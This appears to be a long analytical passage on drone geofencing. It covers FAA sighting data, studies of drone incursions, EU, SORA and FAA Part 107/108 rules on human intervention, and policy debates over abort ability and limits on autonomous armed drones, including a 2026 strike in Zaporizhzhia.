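Every quarter, the FAA publishes reports of drones near airports. The table combines figures from Magill's *FAA Data Shows Drone Sightings Near Airports Nearly Doubled in Second Quarter* (2026) with first-quarter counts for 2024 and 2025 from Drone Industry Review (2025). The totals come from ABC7 New York's *7 On Your Side investigates increase in drone sightings near NYC airports* (2026) and differ slightly from the sums of the quarterly counts.

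| Period | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | 327 | 411 | 320 |
| April–June | – | 617 | 601 |
| July–September | – | 532 | – |
| October–December | – | 304 | – |
| Total | 1,674 | 1,859 | 919 (first half) |

First-quarter sightings rose by 26 per cent in 2025, then fell by 22 per cent in 2026, to slightly below the 2024 figure, although the fence was still gone. The 2025 rise alone therefore doesn't show that removing the fence made things worse. Second-quarter sightings also fell slightly between 2025 and 2026. The near-doubling in Magill's headline compares winter with spring, and sightings usually rise in warmer months.

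These figures suggest that the fence did not have a very large effect. If it had been preventing half of all sightings, removing it should have roughly doubled them, unless something else reduced them at the same time. But a change of 10 or 20 per cent could easily go unnoticed, because the first-quarter count both rose and fell by more than that within two years.

Drones also changed at different times because owners had to install the update. Some kept the old fence after 13 January, and others had never had a current one. The update did not affect drones from other brands. A growing number of drones would also increase sightings, even if pilots behaved as before.

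Many reports of drones near airports may not involve drones. According to the FAA's *Drone Sightings Near Airports*, the reports come from pilots, members of the public and police. In June 2026, an airliner's crew reported a possible drone near Newark, but the FAA and police found no evidence of one. Three days later, a pilot approaching New York's JFK airport reported hitting a drone at about 900 metres, but an inspection found no damage. Another report put a drone near Newark at about 4,900 metres (16,000 feet), where a hobby drone is very unlikely to be. The FAA counts at least 17 confirmed or probable collisions between drones and aircraft in the United States from 2017 to April 2026, far too few to show whether a policy worked.

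### What radio receivers picked up

ASSURE's researchers avoided the problem of mistaken sightings by using receivers that pick up Remote ID signals. They collected data from November 2023 to November 2024, while the American geofence was still in force. The FAA divides the airspace around airports into squares and sets a maximum height for automatic approval in each. The researchers compared the flights they detected with those limits and with LAANC records.

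| Airport | Flights detected in the squares | Flew above the limit | Matched a LAANC approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Columbus, Indiana | 409 | 218 (53%) | 19% |
| Daytona Beach, Florida | 335 | 161 (48%) | 53% |
| Terre Haute, Indiana | 376 | 99 (26%) | 32% |

In all, 43 per cent of the flights went above the limit, and only about a third matched an approval. The rest were not all illegal, because the FAA also grants permissions that do not appear in LAANC. But the flights clustered closer to the airports than the approvals did, and ASSURE says some pilots may never have asked for approval. One drone took off near a fast-food restaurant in Terre Haute and flew over a federal prison and then a county jail.

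DJI made most of the drones in the study, so its fence did not keep drones within the FAA's limits. This supports DJI's point that its zones did not match the official map. The fence may still have prevented some flights, which the receivers could not have counted because the drones never took off.

The same data show that sighting reports miss most drone flights. At Daytona Beach, people reported five drones in the first nine months of 2024, but the receivers detected 161 flights above the height limit between February and August alone. The true number was probably higher, because the receivers had a short range and could not detect drones that were not broadcasting.

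ASSURE predicted that removing the fence would lead to more incursions at airports, prisons and other protected sites. Its data collection ended about two months before the fence was removed, so it could not test the prediction. Putting the same receivers back at the same airports would give a much better comparison than the sightings do.

Incursions were already rising at public events. Dedrone, which sells drone-detection systems, recorded more than 12,600 drones in no-fly zones around US events in 2024, 8 per cent more than in 2023, according to Commercial UAV News. The fence was in force throughout both years. A larger sensor network could account for some of the increase.

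### Wildfires

Incursions at wildfires rose after the change. The Forest Service counted 218 in 2025, compared with 125 in the previous seven years combined (DroneXL, 2026). Of the 218, 184 were at the Palisades and Eaton fires in Los Angeles. The other 34 were still more than the earlier average of about 18 a year. *If You Fly, We Can't* (Magill, 2026) reports 67 incursions in 2026 by late August.

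Better detection explains part of the increase. After the Super Scooper collision, the FBI and local agencies brought in equipment that detects a drone as soon as someone switches it on. They made 49 detections and intercepts in one day. The Los Angeles fires were also burning when DJI made its change, so the 184 incursions include flights from before and after it. A single fire near a city can also make up a large share of a year's incursions. The sheriff reported 26 around Spokane, Washington, on 2 August 2026 alone.

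The official counts differ. The Interior Department's *No Drone Zone Near Wildfires* (2026) lists 53 incursions for 2025, of which 44 interfered with or threatened firefighting aircraft. Neither agency explains the discrepancy.

Drone encounters are also increasing over farmland. AVweb's *Ag Aircraft Drone Encounters Increased In 2025 Season* reports that 20 per cent of agricultural aircraft operators had an unsafe encounter with a drone in 2025. Most fields are probably outside any zone that DJI ever blocked, so the increase suggests that more drones are flying at low level generally. That would raise the wildfire figures too, with or without geofencing.

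At a fire, the people in danger cannot send the drone a command. They have to clear the airspace until it leaves, which can take up to 15 minutes, according to Avitt. Five incursions at an Oregon fire in August 2026 grounded the firefighters' own drones for a night and three heavy helicopters for their last hour of work. Four of the five happened after dark, and officials suspect that some pilots think the restrictions apply only when they can see aircraft overhead. Officials never identified the pilots. *Drone Interferes With Utah Wildfire Response* (Ryan, 2026) reports that emergency managers in Utah used Facebook the same month to beg an unknown pilot to stop.

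By keeping a drone from starting, the old geofence sometimes gave police time to reach its pilot. Without it, police have to find the pilot while the drone is in the air, and ASSURE found that most flights are too short to give them much chance of doing so.

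## What civil aviation rules require

Pilots of small camera drones are legally responsible for them in both the European Union and the United States, as DJI argues. Regulators require more of the aircraft when it is heavier or flies out of sight. Their rules differ most in what a person must still be able to do after the software fails.

### European classes

Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/945 sorts drones into classes. Classes C0 to C4 are for the "open" category, in which people fly drones under 25 kilograms within sight and need no permission for each flight. Drones in classes C1, C2 and C3 must have geo-awareness, a function that lets the pilot load official data on restricted zones and warns the pilot of a possible breach. The drone must also warn the pilot when its positioning is too poor for the function to work.

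This duty does not require the drone to stop. A manufacturer may add a function that blocks entry to a zone, but it must not make the flight less safe and must tell the pilot when it is blocking the drone. DJI could therefore replace its automatic block with a warning in Europe and still meet the class rules. Class C4, meant mostly for model aircraft, by contrast forbids nearly all automatic control beyond stabilisation.

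In the open category, the pilot must be able to keep control of the drone except when the command link fails. EU law calls a flight autonomous only if the pilot cannot intervene in it, and bans such flights in this category. By that definition, a survey drone that follows a stored route under supervision is automatic, not autonomous. If the link fails, a C1, C2 or C3 drone must have a reliable and predictable way to recover it or end the flight.

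In 2020 the EU added two stricter drone classes, C5 and C6, for "standard scenarios". Regulators have already assessed these operations, so a company can declare that it meets the conditions instead of applying for approval. Both scenarios take place over ground that the company controls.

| | C1 to C3 | C5 | C6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the pilot can fly it | Within sight | Within sight, including in populated areas | Beyond sight, in sparsely populated areas |
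| Boundary function | Warning | No duty to stop at a programmed boundary | Must prevent the drone from leaving a programmed volume |
| Speed | Depends on class | A mode limited to 5 m/s | At most 50 m/s |
| Flight termination | No separate device | Independent of the autopilot | Independent of the autopilot and of the boundary function |

The termination device must force the drone down and stop it from continuing to fly horizontally under power. The means by which the pilot activates the device must also be independent. The Goodwood kill switch shared a relay with the flight controls, so it would probably have failed the independence requirement.

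A C6 drone's boundary software must stop an ordinary breach without help, and the pilot has a separate switch to cut the power if that software or the autopilot fails. The pilot has little time to use it. Without observers to help watch the airspace, the drone may fly up to 1 kilometre from the pilot, a distance it can cover in 20 seconds at its maximum speed. Each second of delay carries it another 50 metres. The low-speed mode on a C5 drone gives the pilot more time to react, because at 5 metres per second the same delay carries the drone only 5 metres.

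### Three levels of containment

Companies whose flights do not fit these categories must assess the risk themselves, usually with SORA. Version 2.5 sets low, medium and high levels of containment. The level depends partly on the drone's size and speed, and on how many people are in the adjacent area, the land the drone could reach if it escaped.

SORA sizes that area by assuming that the drone flies on at its maximum speed for three minutes, with a minimum distance of 5 kilometres and a maximum of 35. A drone with a maximum speed of 50 metres per second could fly 9 kilometres in that time. Three minutes is far longer than NASA's pilots needed to respond to an alert, so the calculation describes an escape in which nobody has managed to intervene.

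At the low level, no probable single failure should take the drone out of its operational volume, which is the flight geography plus the contingency volume. A failure is probable if engineers expect it at least once in the life of the equipment. The rule covers failures of the drone and of outside systems that the flight depends on, such as a mobile network. A company can instead show that the drone will leave the volume less than once in 1,000 flight hours. If the drone does leave, the flight must end immediately, but the means of ending it can include a procedure carried out by a person.

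Version 2.0 had only "basic" and "enhanced" containment. The enhanced level allowed less than one exit in 10,000 flight hours and required that no single failure, however unlikely, take the drone beyond the ground risk buffer. Software that could cause such an escape had to meet a recognised development standard. Version 2.5 replaced the two levels with three, and the upper two still protect the outer edge of the buffer as well as the operational volume.

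The levels also require different proof. In SORA generally, a company can simply declare that it meets a low-level requirement, but it needs supporting evidence for a medium one and a check by a competent third party for a high one. The errors in Goodwood's safety documents show why the third-party check matters.

A company that flies 20 drones for 1,000 hours each in a year accumulates 20,000 flight hours. One exit per 1,000 hours would mean 20 exits a year, and one per 10,000 would mean two. These rates cover failures but not attacks. A company cannot use its equipment's reliability to estimate how often someone will send its drones false satellite signals, and JARUS covers deliberate interference in separate guidance.

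The single-failure test is easier to apply to a design than a probability is. An engineer can suppose that one circuit board or radio fails, or that one map file is wrong, and trace the effect through to the motors. This would reveal faults like the misplaced map marker at Ballina.

### Part 107: a pilot who can direct the aircraft

In the United States, most commercial drone pilots fly under Part 107, the FAA's 2016 rule for drones under 55 pounds (25 kilograms). The remote pilot must pass a knowledge test, keep the drone in sight and fly only one at a time. The pilot also "must have the ability to direct the small unmanned aircraft" so that it follows the rules. The National Academies explain that this applies even to a fully autonomous flight, in which the pilot must be able to take direct command.

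FAA guidance on Part 107 accepts orders such as landing now, flying to a new waypoint or returning home as direct command, so the pilot doesn't need a joystick. Sending one of these orders from a tablet can meet the duty, provided the drone carries it out.

The FAA can waive the requirements to keep the drone in sight and to fly only one at a time, which is how companies stage drone shows and fly long inspection routes. It can't waive the requirement that a pilot be able to direct the aircraft. Current American flights beyond visual line of sight therefore combine automation with a certificated pilot who can step in.

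Waivers suit trials better than routine work. An inspection may stretch for dozens of miles, according to *Beyond Line of Sight*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. A company that needs a waiver for every new kind of flight cannot easily plan its work.

### Part 108: a coordinator and an automated drone

On 7 August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, a rule for routine drone flights beyond visual line of sight. It would cover drones up to 1,320 pounds (about 600 kilograms) and let companies fly without a waiver for each operation.

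The FAA's fact sheet describes two kinds of permission under the proposal, a permit and a certificate. The agency could issue permits quickly for lower-risk work such as deliveries and surveys. Companies would need a certificate if the aircraft's size, weight or speed, or the number of drones, raised the risk. A certificate would require a closer review, a safety management system and a training programme.

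Neither route requires a pilot's certificate. An operations supervisor would be responsible for the company's overall safety, and a flight coordinator would watch individual flights. Commercial UAV News reports that the coordinator could intervene if something went wrong but would have no physical control over the aircraft. According to DLA Piper's summary, the coordinator would give high-level commands and the drone would determine how to carry them out. The FAA calls this "simplified user interaction".

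The FAA's proposed rule for flights beyond visual line of sight would shift much of the responsibility for preventing a breach to people who work before take-off. The manufacturer would have to show that the aircraft meets accepted standards. The company flying it would need FAA approval for its flight areas and their boundaries, and would have to stay at or below 400 feet (about 120 metres), according to Perkins Coie's *FAA Proposes New Rule To Normalize Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations*. The rule would also ban flights over open-air gatherings and restrict others by population density.

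For several kinds of flight, an outside company would provide conformance monitoring, a service that compares a drone's actual position with its planned one. PolicyRisk's *FAA Considers Letting Drones Fly Beyond Their Operators’ Sight* (2025) notes that these companies would need their own authorisation under a companion rule, Part 146. Conformance monitoring could catch a drone following a faulty route, but it would miss slow spoofing if it relies on the position the drone reports.

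The requirement for the command link is less precise. The proposal calls for "adequate communications coverage". In *Clear Words, Safer Skies*, Duquette, a former aircraft dispatcher, objects that the phrase has no threshold and offers a maximum delay of 250 milliseconds as an example of a clearer rule. A drone flying at 15 metres per second covers 3.75 metres in that time, compared with 120 metres during an 8-second human response. A limit on the link's delay would therefore make coverage easier to inspect but do little to shorten the total intervention time. Knowing what the drone does when coverage fails would matter more.

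Part 108 would also let companies operate larger fleets, with up to 100 active drones under a package delivery permit and up to 25 under an aerial surveying permit. These limits apply to the company, not to each coordinator. Experts quoted in Autonomy Global's *The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM* read the proposal as allowing one supervisor to oversee a fleet of highly automated drones, though some found its distinctions between levels of oversight inconsistent. If one person were watching 100 drones and a shared fault left 60 seconds to act, they would have 0.6 seconds per drone to correct them one by one.

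### The dispute over manual control

The FAA's proposal says, in a passage quoted by DroneXL, that companies already "rely on technology rather than human interaction or intervention to ensure safe flight". The pilot of a crewed aircraft controls it from the flight deck, but a drone's pilot has less to do as automation improves. The FAA therefore concludes that an individual pilot certificate no longer suits the job, and places the responsibility on the organisation instead. Commercial UAV News calls this arguably the most significant change in the proposal.

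The AVweb guest post *How Part 108 Could Pave the Runway to LA 2028* compares this with airliners, where software manages most of the flight and people monitor it. A weakness of the comparison is that airline crews train extensively to fly by hand when the software disconnects, and a flight coordinator would not.

Many commenters want a pilot to remain able to take over. According to DLA Piper, they object that high-level commands remove human intervention as a backstop. Aloft, which makes airspace software for drone pilots, told the FAA that most flights beyond visual line of sight combine automation and human control, and that thousands of waivers have proven them safe. *Part 108*, from the pilot training company Drone U, accepts that automation should come first but asks the FAA to keep manual override for degraded conditions.

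A panellist in Autonomy Global's *Drone Policy Update* said the proposal prohibits manual control, so drones that have it would not qualify and pilots would have to buy new aircraft. Companies with existing fleets would therefore benefit financially if the rule allowed manual control, even if it prevented no accidents.

The waivers are also weaker evidence than Aloft suggests. They show that the FAA judged many hybrid operations acceptable, but not how often a pilot took over or how often that prevented a breach. The FAA's observation about industry practice doesn't show this either, since companies may rely on technology because it is cheaper. Waiver holders could help settle the question by publishing every override with its cause, response time and result.

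Manual control can add risk when the person using it has little practice, and this is the best reply to the critics. A coordinator beyond visual line of sight would have to steer from a map or delayed video, perhaps after months without using the controls. The pilot of the DJI Matrice M600 that hit a roof realised too late that they had manual control. NASA's trials also support using simple commands that the pilot only has to confirm.

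The Pilot Institute, a training company, noted in comments reported by DroneXL that aircraft dispatchers need a certificate and 200 hours of instruction, while Part 108 sets no standard test for flight coordinators. It feared that some companies would train coordinators as little as possible, and proposed requiring them to hold a Part 107 certificate with an extra rating for autonomous flights beyond visual line of sight. Coordinators would then know more about airspace and weather, but the certificate would not show that they can fly by hand, because Part 107 requires no flying test.

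Another proposal would leave Part 108 largely as it is and add a separate path for low-risk flights. According to DroneXL, a certificated pilot would be responsible for each flight and would either fly manually or supervise a simple programmed route. The proposal's term for this is "human in the loop", although on a programmed route the pilot would supervise rather than approve each action. The separate path would let existing drones continue inspections and mapping, while fully automated fleets would use the FAA's version of the rule.

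Whether manual control helps depends on what has failed. If a motor fault or a gust is pushing the drone off course, the autopilot can usually correct faster than a person. If the drone's position reading is false, a coordinator who has only Hold and Return cannot fix the problem. Manual flight with the satellite input switched off might work, if the coordinator can see where the drone is. A button that lands the drone immediately or ends the flight might also work, and would take much less skill to use.

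The choice of commands therefore matters more than whether there is a joystick. The EU's C6 class combines a programmed route with a termination switch that bypasses the autopilot. A Part 108 drone with a comparable switch would keep a human fallback without requiring an untrained person to fly. The drone would still need a safe place to come down, which is harder to guarantee for a 600-kilogram aircraft than for a small one.

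### A final rule past its deadline

The FAA sent the final Part 108 rule to the White House's regulatory review office on 10 July 2026. Harrison (2026), in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*, reported that its contents were not yet public. The FAA may have changed the provisions on manual control.

Congress had given the FAA 16 months from publication of the proposal to issue the final rule, so it was due on 7 December 2026. The FAA missed that date, and the rule was still under review the next morning, according to *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026). An earlier executive order had pointed to publication in March or April. Until a final rule takes effect, companies still need waivers or exemptions for most of these flights.

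The FAA's proposal has drawn 1,025,014 comments, according to the official record. In January 2026 the agency reopened the comment period only for the rules on which aircraft must give way. The proposal would give drones priority in some places over crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position. AOPA, which represents private pilots, wants every drone flying beyond visual line of sight to detect and avoid other aircraft, whether or not those aircraft broadcast their position.

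This dispute also affects geofences, because a drone that swerves to avoid an aeroplane may have to leave its approved area. A fence that blocks the manoeuvre would keep the drone inside that area but endanger the people on the aeroplane. The company has to decide in advance which limit its software may break, because a coordinator would have only seconds to choose.

### Drawing boundaries around fixed sites

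In May 2026 the FAA proposed a process for owners of certain fixed sites, such as power plants, to request drone restrictions around those sites. Congress had ordered the agency in 2016 to create one. PolicyRisk lists an original comment deadline of 6 July, which the FAA extended to 5 August.

A restriction of this kind is a legal boundary, and it becomes a geofence only when someone loads its coordinates into a drone that enforces them. A company flying under an approved plan could add the site as a keep-out zone, while a hobbyist with a current DJI drone would at most get a warning. Each new site adds an entry that the FAA, mapmakers and drone owners must keep accurate.

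For the site's owner, the main benefit may be legal clarity. A guard who sees a drone inside a published zone has better grounds to call the police than one who sees it over an unmarked fence. But the guard cannot make the drone leave. A drone launched from a road 300 metres away and flown at 15 metres per second arrives in 20 seconds, probably before anyone has found the pilot.

### No limit in seconds

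Neither these rules nor the published Part 108 proposal sets a maximum time for a person to notice and correct a geofence failure. Part 107 requires the ability to direct the drone. The C5 and C6 rules require an independent way to end the flight and an alert when the link is failing. SORA requires an "immediate" end to the flight after the drone leaves its permitted area, but does not define "immediate" in seconds.

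SORA comes closest to limiting intervention time in its requirements for avoiding other aircraft. The drone must carry out the pilot's command within 5 seconds at the low requirement level and within 3 seconds at the medium level. These limits cover only the last two of the eight steps of intervention time.

EASA's default reaction time of 1 second comes closer to addressing how fast a person must step in, but it is only an assumption used to size the contingency volume, and operators don't have to meet it. A company that keeps the default may get its flight area approved without ever timing its operators.

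## Armed drones: limits on area, duration and the chance to abort

Staying inside its boundary is usually enough for a civil drone to comply with the rules. An armed drone that does so can still kill the wrong people, because a geofence limits where a weapon may search or strike but does not distinguish lawful targets from civilians. It therefore also matters how long the weapon may search and whether a person can still call off the attack.

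### What limits on area and time can do

On an armed drone, a geofence works like any other keep-in zone, except that the software must also block attacks outside it. It also fails in the same ways. If false satellite signals shift the drone's estimated position by 200 metres, the area in which it will attack shifts by the same distance.

A time limit is harder to disrupt than an area limit because it needs only a clock. A drone with a ground speed of 30 metres per second that shuts itself down after 60 seconds cannot get more than 1.8 kilometres from where it was when the clock started, whatever position its satellite receiver gives.

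A time limit also stops a weapon from acting on old information. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a formation of tanks seen 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. A tank moving at 10 metres per second could be 12 kilometres away by then, so the drones might have to search a circle of about 450 square kilometres. Two minutes after the sighting, the circle would cover 4.5 square kilometres.

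Civilians are also less likely to wander into a short attack than a long one. Suppose people enter the area at random, about one every 10 minutes. The chance that at least one person arrives is about 3 per cent during a 20-second attack and 86 per cent during a 20-minute search. This calculation leaves out people who were already there. To protect them, someone has to check the area before the launch, or the software has to recognise them.

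### Twenty seconds to call off an attack

A drone flying at 30 metres per second reaches a target 600 metres away in 20 seconds. If a bus pulls up beside the target as those 20 seconds begin, the operator has much less than 20 seconds to decide whether to abort, because the alert, the link delay and the abort manoeuvre all take up part of that time.

If the drone has fixed wings and banks at 30 degrees, its turn radius is about 159 metres. To stay at least 66 metres from the target, it must start turning 159 metres away, 5.3 seconds before it would hit. Cutting the motors would not allow a later decision, because from a height of 100 metres the drone would travel about 135 metres forward as it fell, still carrying its explosive.

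If the alert takes 1 second to appear, and the picture and the command together take 1 second to cross the link, the operator has 20 − 5.3 − 1 − 1 = 12.7 seconds to notice, understand, decide and act. The table repeats the calculation for other distances and compares the results with the Lincoln Laboratory model of how pilots respond to an urgent traffic warning. The speeds and delays are illustrative.

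| Distance at the first sign of trouble | Time to impact | Time left for the operator | Modelled responses that come too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 m | 30 s | 22.7 s | 3% |
| 600 m | 20 s | 12.7 s | 18% |
| 450 m | 15 s | 7.7 s | 42% |
| 300 m | 10 s | 2.7 s | 85% |

These shares are probably optimistic for weapons. An operator who must tell on video whether a figure is a soldier or a civilian may need longer than a pilot avoiding traffic, and may get no alert.

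### What the Pentagon requires

The main American policy is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to complete an attack within a time frame and geographic area that match the commander's and operator's intentions. A weapon that cannot do so must end the attack or get further input from the operator before continuing.

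For weapons that need senior approval, three officials must verify before formal development begins that the design meets this requirement. Operators must also have clear procedures for switching functions on and off, and the controls must show the system's status.

The directive sets no maximum area or duration, so a commander can set limits that allow a two-hour search of a large district. As written, it also allows a weapon that has lost contact with its operator to continue an attack if it can finish within its limits. If it can't, it must end the attack, because it can't receive further instructions.

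How far a person can intervene depends on the category of weapon:

| Category | Who selects the target | Ability to stop an attack | Senior review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | The operator, who picks one target or a specific group | Not always required after launch | No |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon | Required | Yes, except for some defences against incoming attacks |
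| Other autonomous | The weapon | Not required | Yes, except for some non-lethal systems |

The first category includes "fire and forget" missiles, which home in on a target by themselves after launch. The crew follows procedures that make it likely that only the chosen target will be in front of the missile's sensor when it switches on. This also limits area and time, though on a very small scale.

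For the second category, the operator must be able to stop the attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The directive does not specify a time in seconds or how often the operator must succeed. The exception covers weapons that defend bases, vehicles or ships against objects such as incoming missiles, where there may be too little time for a person to approve each shot.

CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the 2012 edition of the policy neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a "human in the loop". The 2023 edition doesn't either. It calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which a person can exercise before launch.

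The directive lists jamming and spoofing among the causes of failure that developers must plan for, but it only requires them to reduce the risk of unintended attacks to an acceptable level, not to the lowest possible one. The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review when the military need is urgent. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the Pentagon to limit these waivers and make its reviews transparent. It also noted that the directive does not cover the CIA, which has used armed drones too.

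In 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days. No revised edition appears to have been made public by early December. Just Security recommends that the update define "specific target group" more tightly, which would help settle whether the drones in its example may hunt scattered tanks one by one.

### The Red Cross and the UN talks

Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, has called for binding international limits on how long, how widely and on what scale autonomous weapons may operate. It also calls for human supervision that allows people to intervene and deactivate the weapons in time.

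The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) also proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, since software might attack soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. The only objects it would let autonomous weapons attack are "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. A civilian bus can be a lawful target while it carries troops, but not after they get off. A tank is much less likely to change status between launch and strike, so a judgement made before launch stays valid for longer.

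Governments have discussed these ideas for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. A draft of December 2025 from the expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), contained the most specific limits. Under it, states should:

- limit the types of target, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of attacks a weapon can carry out by itself;
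- keep the weapon within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects;
- prevent the system from significantly changing its own mission limits without a person;
- make sure that people can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.

If "and/or" is read as "and", every weapon would need a way for a person to stop it, whereas "or" would let a state launch a drone that no one can recall, provided it switches itself off after a set time.

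The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Nearly 130 countries agreed to the text, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The text describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

Negotiators changed the passages on human control until the end. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the final week of talks, records the chair moving these passages to an informal evening meeting the day before the deadline. The December wording shows what governments were considering, but the adopted wording may therefore differ. At a meeting a week later, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the chair said the adopted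 text requires human control and judgement and specifies how people exercise them.

Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others weakened the text. The final version no longer mentions predictability or reliability, which the ICRC had called essential in August. Without them, limits on area and time are less effective, because a commander has to predict what a weapon will do in an area to judge whether it is small enough.

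The definition may also make limits harder to apply. An earlier draft described a weapon and "functionally integrated" components, while the adopted text refers to parts "operating together". EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) argues that the adopted wording could include a loose network in which one sensor finds a target, another confirms it and a third system fires. A geofence on the drone that fires would not limit where the other sensors look for targets.

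On 21 November 2026, the convention's members agreed to start developing rules, but not to negotiate a treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this limit to opposition from the United States and Russia. The experts have two years to draft a text, and whether it will be binding is still undecided, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). During the conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 governments in favour of binding rules, but the convention's members decide by consensus, so a few objectors can block them.

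### How jamming removes the chance to abort

In Ukraine, jamming often cuts the command link between a drone and its pilot. Onboard guidance lets the drone continue its attack without the link, but the attack is then harder to stop because an order to abort would need that same link.

The earlier a person hands over control, the longer the drone flies with nobody able to abort the attack. Early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American attack drone, could pursue a chosen target after losing the link, but Just Security reports that operators usually flew it until the final dive. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators selected the final targets on screen, and the drones could continue if the signal failed. If an operator hands over control 600 metres from the target and the drone flies at 30 metres per second, nobody can call off the attack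 during its last 20 seconds.

Other drones fly without a control link from the start. DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) describes Russian Molniya drones that carried a camera and a computer but no control antenna. Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city they have attacked, is about 14 kilometres from the front. A drone flying at 30 metres per second would take almost eight minutes to cover that distance. People could enter or leave the target area during that time, and nobody could abort the attack.

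A military would want a drone without a receiver because radio links can be jammed. Designers who leave out the receiver also give up the chance to abort, even when no one is jamming.

An operator's chance to abort can also depend on policy. The Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril, can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to decide whether to attack or abort once the drone had found a target. Such a policy works only while the operator has a link to the drone, unless the drone is programmed not to attack when it receives no command.

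### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a Molniya drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Ukrainian air defence commanders and the team that examined the wreckage told *The New York Times* that it flew without a human pilot. By their account, which DroneXL relays, Russian operators sent it towards the station and its software then chose the exact target, most likely propane tanks. The drone failed to get around an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering there.

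The evidence supports some parts of this account better than others:

| Evidence reported by Ukrainian officials | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No radio antenna in this or other Molniya wrecks, and no transmissions from the half-dozen drones in the wave | Nobody could steer the drone or call off the attack | Whether it chose a target or flew to a stored position |
| An Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer able to process images | The drone could analyse camera pictures on board | Whether it used them to navigate, to find a target or both |
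| Stored images of the terrain | It could navigate by camera | How it chose its target |
| Readable code listing objects to attack | Someone had prepared the software to recognise certain targets | Which object, if any, it selected on this flight |
| The impact on a wall | The drone did not reach its presumed target | What it was aiming at |

An earlier Russian drone, the V2U, used the same model of computer to compare camera pictures with stored terrain when it could not rely on GPS. DroneXL therefore goes too far in arguing that a drone flying to fixed coordinates would have no use for one. The code is much better evidence. If investigators read it correctly, the software did more than navigate.

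Even so, only a flight record could show what the drone's software did in the last seconds, because the code shows only what it was able to do. All the evidence comes from one side in the war. An independent examination of the code would make the account more convincing, as would matching the code to this drone, since the officials described wreckage from several attacks.

The claim about the missing abort option has the strongest support. A person watching the street could have seen people sheltering but had no way to stop the drone.

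A tighter geofence would probably not have saved them either. If the officials are right, people had already chosen the petrol station, and the victims were close to the presumed target. The city's acting mayor counted 54 Russian drone attacks on its petrol stations in 24 days, which suggests the choice was deliberate. The ICRC's proposed rule would have excluded the target, since a propane tank at a petrol station is not a military objective by nature.

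### Whether judgement before launch is enough

Those who want a guaranteed ability to intervene argue that a decision to attack can become wrong after launch because soldiers may surrender, vehicles may move or civilians may arrive. Austria told the UN meeting in September that humans must always remain in control of autonomous weapons, and warned that differing national interpretations could undermine the law. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that supporters of new rules also see a gap in accountability, because the laws of war place duties on states and people, not machines.

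Russia told the same meeting that existing law covers these weapons. It accepts that human control is important but wants each state to decide what form it takes. It also argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. The United States also opposes new binding rules, but its directive is stricter than Russia's position because it requires testing, legal review and limits that match the commander's intentions.

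Commanders already use weapons they cannot recall, such as artillery shells, and the law judges an attack mainly by what its commander knew or should have known when ordering it. By that reasoning, a drone that attacks one identified tank within 20 seconds needs no abort function, since little can change in that time and the table above shows how often a person would be too late. An abort function that exists only in name could do harm by making commanders less careful about what they launch.

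The longer an armed drone searches, the less it resembles an artillery shell. A shell lands near the point its crew chose, while a searching drone can strike anything in its area that its software mistakes for a target. The commander has approved a category of objects without seeing the one the drone will hit. Tight limits on area and time reduce the number of possible mistakes but do not correct any that the software makes.

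No one can guarantee the chance to abort an attack, because radio links can fail in a war. The closest substitute is a drone that stops its attack when the link fails, unless a person confirmed the target within the last few seconds. This protects civilians who arrive late in an attack, but it also lets an enemy defeat the weapon by jamming it, which onboard guidance is meant to prevent. States that face heavy jamming have the strongest military reason to reject a rule requiring this, and their drones are also the most likely to be out of contact when something changes at the target.
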